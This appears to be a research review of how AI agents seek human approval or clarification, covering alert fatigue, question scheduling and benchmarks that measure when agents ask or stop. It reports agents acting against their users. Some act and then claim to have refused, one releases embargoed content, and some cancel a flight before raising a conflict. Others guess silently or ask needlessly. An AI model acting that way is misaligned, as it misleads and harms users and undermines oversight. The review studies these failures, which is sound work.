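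Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the check may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

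### What research on alarms adds

Alarm designers have faced the same trade-off for decades. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, they usually set the threshold very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. People may then respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means leaving the matter alone while it is silent. With an AI agent, a person complies by taking its requests for help seriously and relies on it by doing other work until it asks.

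Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group worked without an aid, and the other three each had a different aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One aid was always right. Another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty aids were therefore right in 60% of the 80 trials.

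| Aid | Time to report a failure | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Misses failures | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Raises false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Students whose aid flagged every failure but raised false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They responded to 93% of its true alarms, but they seem to have double-checked the gauge each time. They also controlled the target less well while the aid was silent, so false alarms reduced both compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the aid's silence). Misses reduced only reliance, since students reacted to the miss-prone aid's alarms as quickly as to the perfect aid's.

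These results don't show that an agent's unnecessary requests are worse than its missed failures. Each group had only about eight students, and those with the miss-prone aid could also watch the gauge, so they caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight can't monitor it this way.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images with the help of red and green signals. Students used the green all-clear when 95% of the red warnings were correct but disregarded it when only 75% were, although the all-clear was right 90% of the time in both cases. So false alarms again reduced reliance. But Wiczorek and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while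 compliance fell only after a larger rise in false alarms.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers watched dashcam videos and reported hazards. Warning beeps helped them react faster when every beep was correct, even though a fifth of the hazards came without one. In a second experiment that included false alarms, the beeps did not help, whether the system was right 80% or 50% of the time. It also added videos without hazards, so the false alarms were not the only change. According to *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to make way after a later true alarm, but two false alarms were no worse than one.

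The clearest evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 497 alerts from live operations in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). Each alert warned that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the radar. This result may not carry over to people who approve an agent's commands, because they have often seen nothing of the problem before the prompt appears.

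Evidence from real clinics is mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians who received more than a million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were not less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. If people respond similarly to agents' requests, repeating a question within one task may do more harm than asking new questions over many weeks.

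Approval prompts differ from these alarms in two ways that probably make fatigue worse. About half the alerts in the student and air traffic studies were true, whereas nearly all approval prompts concern safe commands. Also, a controller who ignores an alert still has the radar, but a user who approves a prompt without reading it lets the agent go ahead.

### Losing the skill to review

Approval fatigue within a session may pass after a rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that there is also a slower harm, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mainly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it, and gradually loses the skill needed to spot the agent's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared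 its operator is for the rare case it can't handle.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agents' requests then become harder to review well, even if they don't become more frequent.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes for review together. This should reduce interruptions, but the review comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Another proposal is to plant known errors among the requests, much as Anthropic did, and give reviewers a break or more training when they miss one. However, each planted error gives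 reviewers another request to read, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent expects the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust an agent more just because it gives one.

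Their evidence is stronger for tiredness than for lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from programmers' self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and Anthropic's tester study covers only single sessions. They call for research on how overseers of agents change over time and on whether the proposed remedies work.

### Several agents sharing one person

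Someone who runs five agents at once receives 50 prompts if each agent sends ten. The agents' questions also have to wait for one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which each agent's task lacks one detail. In each period, an agent can search old records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, carry on while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to each delay, search, interruption and answer.

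One might expect an agent with other work to put off asking, but the opposite can be true. Suppose that a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is free half the time, and there is a 50% chance that a single search will find the answer. The model then gives these expected costs:

| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
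| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before it bothers the person. If it has other work, searching delays that work, but it can keep working while it waits for an answer, so it should ask at once and search only if the person is busy. This raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowers the total penalty.

When several questions are waiting, it seems natural to score each by its urgency and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed from each task alone always gives the best choice. In their example, the person is always free and three tasks are waiting:

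- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching.
- Task B costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer its question.

When only A and B are waiting, the expected cost is 6.100 if the person answers A first and 6.135 if they answer B first. When C is also waiting, it is 7.650 for A first and 7.360 for B first, because A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, leaving the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each task cannot produce both orderings.

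Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest cost for each task as if it had the person to itself, then how much sharing the person adds to the cost for each pair of tasks. For example, if two agents can only wait, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is free half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2. The policy sums these amounts to estimate future costs, and chooses whatever minimises the immediate cost plus that estimate.

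On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum. It was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask. Most of this reduction came from planning each task sensibly. Coordinating across tasks lowered the cost by only 1.1% on average, compared with a policy that planned each task sensibly but ignored the others. The benefit of coordination grew with the number of tasks, reaching 12% with 48 tasks.

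The researchers also tried the policy with language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchase, with a script playing the person. When the person was free a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination cut costs by an average of 11% compared with planning each task separately. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks in that setting. When the person was always free and searching was expensive, coordination saved nothing, because the agents asked every question under both policies.

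The policy depends on good estimates of how often the person is free and how likely each search is to succeed. When it underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, it did slightly worse than planning each task separately. The model also assumes that the person always answers correctly, no matter how many questions arrive. If people read less carefully as requests mount up, a question from one agent delays the other agents and makes them more likely to get wrong answers, so the policy should penalize questions more heavily than it does.

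## What tests of language-model agents have found

To get missing information from a person, an agent must notice the gap, decide to ask instead of guessing, and ask a question whose answer fills the gap. The kitchen robot can fail at each step. It may overlook the second bowl, see both bowls and take the nearer one without asking, or ask "Shall I start now?" instead of asking which bowl to use. Any of these mistakes can lead it to microwave the metal bowl, but each needs a different remedy.

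### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from 150 coding tasks, in which the agent changes a large existing program, and 150 database tasks, in which it turns a question into an SQL query. Annotators put 1,131 blockers into these tasks. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary value is missing, as when a task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. In 36%, the wording is ambiguous, as in "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

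Most blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent can't do well by sending a list of questions at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 61% with access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task text and a way to ask.

The helper is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, that compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question is about one of them, the helper returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one. The helper recognised 91% of the questions that people judged relevant and wrongly rejected the rest.

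The main score, Ask-F1, combines the precision of the agent's questions with its recall of the blockers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues first tested four models. Each model had three attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask for the missing information.

| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Database tasks: had to ask | Coding tasks: told everything | Coding tasks: had to ask |
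|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The fall is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. With four blockers and a 61% chance of resolving each, an agent would resolve all four only 14% of the time if the chances were independent. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

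The paper's full results cover ten models:

| Model | Database tasks: precision / recall | Coding tasks: precision / recall | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% / 52% | 43% / 55% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% / 63% | 27% / 35% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% / 61% | 26% / 35% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% / 55% | 30% / 27% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% / 59% | 48% / 36% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65% / 43% | 55% / 14% | 15% |
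| GPT-5.4 | 54% / 23% | 52% / 27% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22% / 22% | 17% / 35% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41% / 22% | 36% / 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% / 14% | 57% / 24% | 4% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked between one and two questions per task, and more than half of those questions addressed a blocker. They missed most blockers because they asked so few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per coding task, more than the average of 3.6 blockers per task, but only about 1.2 of those questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, compared with an average of four blockers per task.

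Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. Acting on false beliefs accounted for 76–89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though it had read that the column did not exist in the live database. Being able to ask for help made little difference to this pattern.

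Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as much text as other models, but often did not make the decisive call. It also sometimes submitted an answer after writing that the task was impossible. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that this accounted for 45% of one class of its failures, but that is 9 of 20 runs, in which it had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20.

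Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it had a helper. Without one, it never made the decisive call in 56% of its tool-use failures on database tasks. With one, that share fell to 18%, and most of the remaining failures were calls with wrong details. Trinh and colleagues regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family, but they also report that the families looked much more alike on coding tasks.

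Newer models do far better. On the Trinh and colleagues leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 has what appears to be a success rate of 80%, compared with 77% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. Different test conditions may explain part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper. Even so, a model can hardly solve 80% of these tasks without resolving every blocker in most of them, so the best models must miss far fewer blockers than earlier models. Success rates don't show how many unnecessary questions the models asked. Training can reduce both missed blockers and unnecessary questions, since Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports large gains in Ask-F1 for a model it trained to ask.

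### Missing details and reasons to stop

Every HiL-Bench task requires several questions, so an agent can't lose points for asking about a fully specified task. Two other tests include tasks that the agent should do without asking.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone and a log of 3,051 things its owner had done. Each task leaves out details. The agent can work out some of them from the log, but only the owner knows the others. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past bookings show which restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Recall here is the share of owner-only details that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of its requests that obtained an owner-only detail it did not already have, so asking for the name of the usual restaurant lowers precision.

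All seven agents asked for help too little. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at about 44%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash the lowest, at 11%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so 23% to 40% of each agent's requests were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got everything right for its particular owner in only 48% of tasks.

*AgentAbstain* covers a wider range of reasons to stop. It has 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, a single detail makes it wrong to act in the second task, such as a missing value, conflicting instructions, a broken tool or a danger that appears during the task. The agent passes the second task if it asks for clarification or refuses, so the results mainly show whether it stopped at the right time, not whether it asked well.

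Across 17 models, agents correctly went ahead in an average of 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, and correctly held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they should not. The tasks are paired, and an agent is right on a pair only if it passes both tasks, so an agent that chooses at random scores at most 25% on pairs.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in a pair right |
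|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

The paired scores are almost equal, but Gemini more often went ahead when it should have stopped, and Claude more often failed to complete a task it should have done. For both models, the paired score is close to the product of the other two scores, as we would expect if success on one task were independent of success on its partner. Across all the models, passing the first task went with a very slightly lower chance of passing the second. Being able to do the work therefore doesn't seem to make a model better at knowing when to stop.

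The failures to hold back also differ in the harm they do. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it delivered what the user asked for. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never told the user what was wrong. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

### Noticing the gap

Agents notice a problem more easily when something visibly fails. In *AgentAbstain*, agents completed both tasks correctly in 67% of the pairs where the necessary tool was missing, but in 28% of those where two pieces of evidence conflicted, such as a file labelled 2024 and a register that dated it 2025. The phone agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the owner's preferred option was unavailable.

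Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found a similar difference. Models were often better at spotting false statements, which clash with the search results, than at spotting descriptions that fit several things. The researchers tested them on DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer, into which they had written 463 ambiguities. One question originally concerned a studio's game that had won a particular bronze prize. In the altered version the game only "won an award", which fits two of the studio's games. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue, and no later search will reveal the mistake.

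Missing information in a request is hardest to notice when the software fills it in. Ning and colleagues read failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found cases they call silent defaults. For example, an agent that was asked to book a round trip but given no dates kept the dates the app had already entered and never treated them as a choice.

Giving agents more information about the owner doesn't solve this problem. As Ning and colleagues gave the agents more of the owner's history, the agents asked fewer unnecessary questions, but recall did not rise. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 34% with no history to 21% with the full history. One possible explanation is that a long record of past behaviour makes a guess about the present seem safer than it is.

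### Deciding to ask

Agents that notice a gap often guess anyway, which Ning and colleagues call a silent guess. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask, but then inferred an answer from what the owner had done before. Helping agents detect uncertainty would not by itself prevent this error.

*AgentAbstain* found that, in tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. This doesn't prove that the model grasped the information's importance, but in some runs it plainly did. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, and then produced the protected content.

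The timing of the decision also matters. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then the user had lost the seat.

The agents refused or asked for help in 63% of the tasks that involved changing something and 62% of those that only called for information. If they had weighed the consequences of failure, they would have held back more often from making changes. Some of the changes were easy to undo, but the agents seem to have used much the same threshold for both kinds of task.

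In DiscoBench, many agents kept searching when they should have asked. Tao and colleagues compared 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached. Models got past 93% of these points when they searched and then asked, 57% when they guessed after at most three searches, and 52% when they guessed after more than three. The researchers interpret the long searches as a sign that the model had found several candidates and still did not ask. Harder points may instead have led to more searching, which would also explain why models did slightly worse after more searches. But every model did much better when it asked.

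### Asking the right question

In DiscoBench, models had more trouble recognising when to ask than asking the right question. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the most accurate model, asked about only 47% of the ambiguities, but it asked the right question at 94% of the points where it asked. Qwen3.6-Max asked the right question about as reliably, though it asked so rarely that its figure rests on very few cases. MiniMax M2.7 asked more often, and its question was right 79% of the time. It both asked the right question and then got past the difficulty at only 61% of the points where it asked, compared with 89% for Doubao.

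Agents targeted their questions much less well in a test with more varied users. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the instructions for 74 web tasks in the words of different people, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. These simulated users often left out requirements and added wishes of their own. The same model then answered the agent's questions in character. Across nine agents, the average share of the original task completed fell from 69% to 44%.

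Most agents rarely asked for help when the task was to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other agent asked in more than 5%. On tasks that required an action, such as booking or sending something, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%.

The nine agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them, or roughly 24, were about an omitted requirement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65 questions, of which 42%, or roughly 27, were about an omitted requirement.

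Not all of the 53% should count as unnecessary. On action tasks, agents asked in 16% of the runs where the user had told them to act and in 78% of those where the user had wanted to review the action first. In the latter runs, they mostly asked for confirmation. These requests were needed because the users had asked to confirm, even though a confirmation repeats what the user has already said.

Good questions did not always help. When an agent asked about an omitted requirement, it went on to meet that requirement in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. Part of the problem was that 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. The agent failed in all four runs but succeeded in the run with the original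 instruction, where it asked nothing.

### Telling agents to ask more

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling off-the-shelf programming agents to ask more questions on HiL-Bench tasks. With its normal settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The same two models had solved 29% and 27% in the simpler program used for the original benchmark. Some off-the-shelf agents strongly discourage or prevent questions once coding has started, so how often a model asks depends a good deal on the software around it.

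The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and instructions on when to use it. In one version, the instructions were that the agent "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail the task. With this wording, Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, and its success rate rose to 53%. Claude Code asked only about one more question per run and reached 12%. It responded better to a rule against using hints in the existing code to resolve doubts, and its best result was 15%. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but it would lead to many needless questions in an ordinary project.

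Ning and colleagues measured what such a change does to both errors. They had two agents go through the task and the owner's history before starting, list what they could not work out, and ask about it. The published rates imply that the tasks contained 113 details that only the owner knew, which gives these counts:

| Agent | Owner-only details obtained | Unnecessary requests | Recall | Precision | Task success |
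|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 19 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| With clarification phase | 96 | 130 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 | 10 | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| With clarification phase | 78 | 50 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

For each extra detail it obtained, Claude Sonnet 5 made about 1.7 extra unnecessary requests and Qwen3.8-27B about 0.7. The change had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for asking. The agents could find most of the missing details when they had to look for them, so their low recall in the normal setting was not simply due to a lack of ability.

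A milder hint had a similar effect in DiscoBench. Adding a warning to the prompt that questions might be ambiguous raised the average F1 for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65% across ten models. The share of correct final answers rose less, from 29% to 34%, and fell slightly for two of the ten models.

Requiring an agent to ask a question can fail to improve its results. Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. With the varied users, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, but task completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, success fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks that had succeeded now failed, and one that had failed now succeeded. In the five new failures, the simulated user had answered the agent's question with a condition that was not in the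 instructions, and the agent followed it.

In 60% of the runs in that test that scored lower than with the original instruction, the agent had acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Only 17% lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned, so missing information was not the main reason for failure. Asking more questions can do little to prevent errors in using information the agent already has.

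### Which error is more common

Most of these tests found more missed gaps than unnecessary questions, but *FDE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents vague business requests and asks for a finished product, found the opposite. GPT-6 Astra asked about 84% of what it needed to ask about (recall), but 37% of its questions were necessary (precision). Four other models had recalls of 55–71% and precisions of 35–40%.

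The table below compares some of the best results on both measures.

| Test | Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench, database tasks | GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% |
| HiL-Bench, coding tasks | GPT-5.5 | 55% | 43% |
| iPrefBench | Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 66% |
| iPrefBench, with clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 61% |
| DiscoBench | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 47% | 94% |
| *FDE-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 37% |

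The rows are only roughly comparable because each test defines a needed question differently. The DiscoBench precision, for example, counts points in the search at which the agent asked, not single questions. Still, no agent in the table reaches 70% on both measures. Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to doing well on both sides in *AgentAbstain*, with 77% and 79%, but it got both tasks right in only 59% of pairs. The models that now lead HiL-Bench may be better, but their success rates alone are not enough to tell.

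The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra asks for help more often than earlier GPT models, and more often needlessly. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely asked, and their questions were relevant more often than not. GPT-6 Astra asked more than any other model in *PersonaCUABench*, but most of its questions were not about information the user had left out. In *FDE-Bench*, it had the highest recall of the five models but one of the lowest precisions. These results are consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers that the model is more likely to stop and ask, but the tests differ too much to measure the change.

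Better models may also ask more often without that being the reason their work is better. Across 18 combinations of model and surrounding program in *FDE-Bench*, recall and the quality of the finished work had a correlation of 0.83. Among programs running the same model, the correlation was −0.31, which could be due to chance. Moving a model to a program in which it asked more raised recall for six of seven models, but lowered precision for six and the quality of the work for five.

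## How evaluation choices favour asking or acting

Suppose an agent asks in 80% of the situations where it needs help and in 10% of those where it doesn't. Its test score depends on which tasks the evaluator picks and how the evaluator scores requests for help.

### How often the tasks call for help

The table shows what this agent would do in 1,000 situations at three base rates.

| Situations needing help | Needed requests | Unnecessary requests | Precision | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if it never asked |
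|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 89.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 89.9% | 99% |

The agent distinguishes the two kinds of situation equally well in every row. If half the situations call for help, it has few chances to ask needlessly, so its precision looks excellent. If only 1% call for help, it makes about twelve unnecessary requests for each needed one, and an agent that never asks makes more correct decisions. A test in which help is often needed therefore favours agents that ask readily.

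Most tests of asking have a very high base rate of tasks that give the agent a reason to stop or ask. The rate is 50% in *AgentAbstain* and in Matsnev's experiments, and 100% in HiL-Bench. The rate in ordinary work is harder to know. It is probably low for approvals, since nearly all the commands that programming agents propose are safe, and higher for missing details, since people rarely write complete instructions.

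At the highest threshold in Matsnev's simulated household, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp had a precision of 80% and the best F1 in his threshold experiment. Its precision would fall to 17% if only 5% of instructions were incomplete and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

Evaluators have a good reason to include so many cases that need help. At a base rate of 1%, a test with 100 tasks would contain one such case on average, which is far too few to measure recall. They can keep the artificial mix and still be fair if they publish the recall and the false-alarm rate, because readers can then work out the precision for their own base rate:

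precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

This assumes that the two rates carry over to ordinary work, and they may not. Matsnev's deletions left household instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". A real user is more likely to say "put the mug away" in a kitchen with two cupboards, and an agent could easily miss the ambiguity.

### Agents that always or never ask

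An agent that asks on every task has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, the share of tasks that need a question. Its F1 is therefore 2 × base rate ÷ (1 + base rate), which is 0.67 when half the tasks need a question and 0.10 when 5% do.

This baseline is hard to beat. In the simulated store, Matsnev's two-number method had an average F1 of 0.46 at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.29 at 0.75. Of the 15 combinations of model and threshold, only GLM-4.7 at 0.5 scored above the baseline of 0.67. The household averages at the two lower thresholds, 0.71 and 0.68, are barely above it. The method raised F1 in the store from 0.18 to 0.46 at the default threshold, but an agent that asked at random could make the same gain by asking on 43% of tasks instead of 11%.

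The result is still poor when measured by the share of correct decisions. The five models in the store were right 49% of the time on average, while always asking, never asking or tossing a coin would each have been right about half the time. GLM-4.7 was right 72% of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B was right only 21% of the time, so the opposite of its decisions would have been right 79% of the time.

Never asking gets an F1 of zero because its recall is zero. Always asking and never asking get such different scores only because the evaluator has labelled the cases that need help "positive". Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that F1 can change completely if the positive and negative classes are swapped. If "positive" meant a task the agent should do alone, and half the tasks were of that kind, never asking would score 0.67 and always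 asking would score zero.

### What the errors are divided by

In the GPT-4 tests by Liang and colleagues, KnowNo acted wrongly on 7.9% of all tasks and a plain prompt on 13.4%, or about 16 and 27 wrong actions in a test of 200 tasks. The difference nearly disappears when counting only the tasks where each method acted without asking. KnowNo was wrong on 35.3% of those tasks and the plain prompt on 36.2%. KnowNo took fewer wrong actions overall mainly because it acted without asking on only 22.5% of tasks, compared with 37% for the plain prompt.

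The first pair of figures is the right one for someone who sees the robot set off without asking and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong this time. The second pair matters more to someone who has to replace broken microwaves.

Dividing an agent's errors by all tasks favours asking, because an agent that always asks has an error rate of zero. If errors are divided only by the tasks the agent did alone, needless requests can raise the error rate, because they shrink the denominator without removing any errors. Suppose an agent acts alone on 50 tasks and gets 5 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If it instead asks about 25 of the tasks it would have got right, it still makes 5 errors, but its error rate doubles to 20%.

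Neither denominator shows how many unnecessary requests KnowNo made to avoid those 11 wrong actions. Most of the published over-ask rates are consistent with a total of 78 unambiguous tasks. If that total is right, KnowNo asked needlessly about 40 times and the plain prompt 3 times, so KnowNo made more than three extra unnecessary requests for each wrong action it avoided.

A measure can reward needless caution. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for language models answering factual questions. The rate is the share of a model's guesses among the questions it either declined or got wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%. A month earlier, the firm had given Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%.

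Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it also declines 25 questions that it would have answered correctly, the rate falls to 25 out of 75, or 33%, although it gives just as many wrong answers. A model that declined everything would have a rate of 0%. The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon is good only if the model also answers most of the questions it knows, which the rate doesn't measure.

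### The threshold that F1 prefers

F1 is meant to balance the two errors, but it uses a fixed balance that ignores how serious each error is. For the invented table of 1,000 decisions, F1 is 0.50 at the high threshold, 0.54 at the middle one and 0.39 at the low one. It is therefore highest at the middle threshold however serious a failure is, although the cost totals were lowest at the high threshold for minor failures and at the low threshold for serious ones.

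Lipton and colleagues worked out which threshold gives the best F1. Their result is easier to see if we write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × needed requests ÷ (all requests + all situations needing help)

Suppose the agent considers asking in one more situation, where it has a probability *p* of failing alone. The request adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, 2*p* to the top. F1 therefore rises only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. At the best threshold, the agent asks when

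p ≥ best F1 ÷ 2

This holds if its probabilities are well calibrated. In the table of 1,000 decisions, the best F1 is 0.54, so the threshold is half that, 27%. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds requests of which 30% are needed, which is above 27%. Moving on to the low one adds requests of which only 10% are needed. Under the cost rule, 27% would be the right threshold if a failure were about 3.7 times as bad as a request.

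But that ratio comes from the quality of the agent's uncertainty score, not from anyone's choice. With a better score and a best F1 of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 45%, even though failures would be no less harmful. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so an agent tuned for F1 always treats a failure as at least twice as bad as a request. Tuning for F1 makes an agent that renames files too cautious and one that erases backups far too willing to act without asking.

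The threshold also depends on the other cases in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the best policy flags a case with a probability of 10% if that is the highest probability in the batch. If all the other cases in a large batch have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 33%, so the best policy does not flag the same case. But whether an agent should ask before sending an email can hardly depend on how risky its other tasks are.

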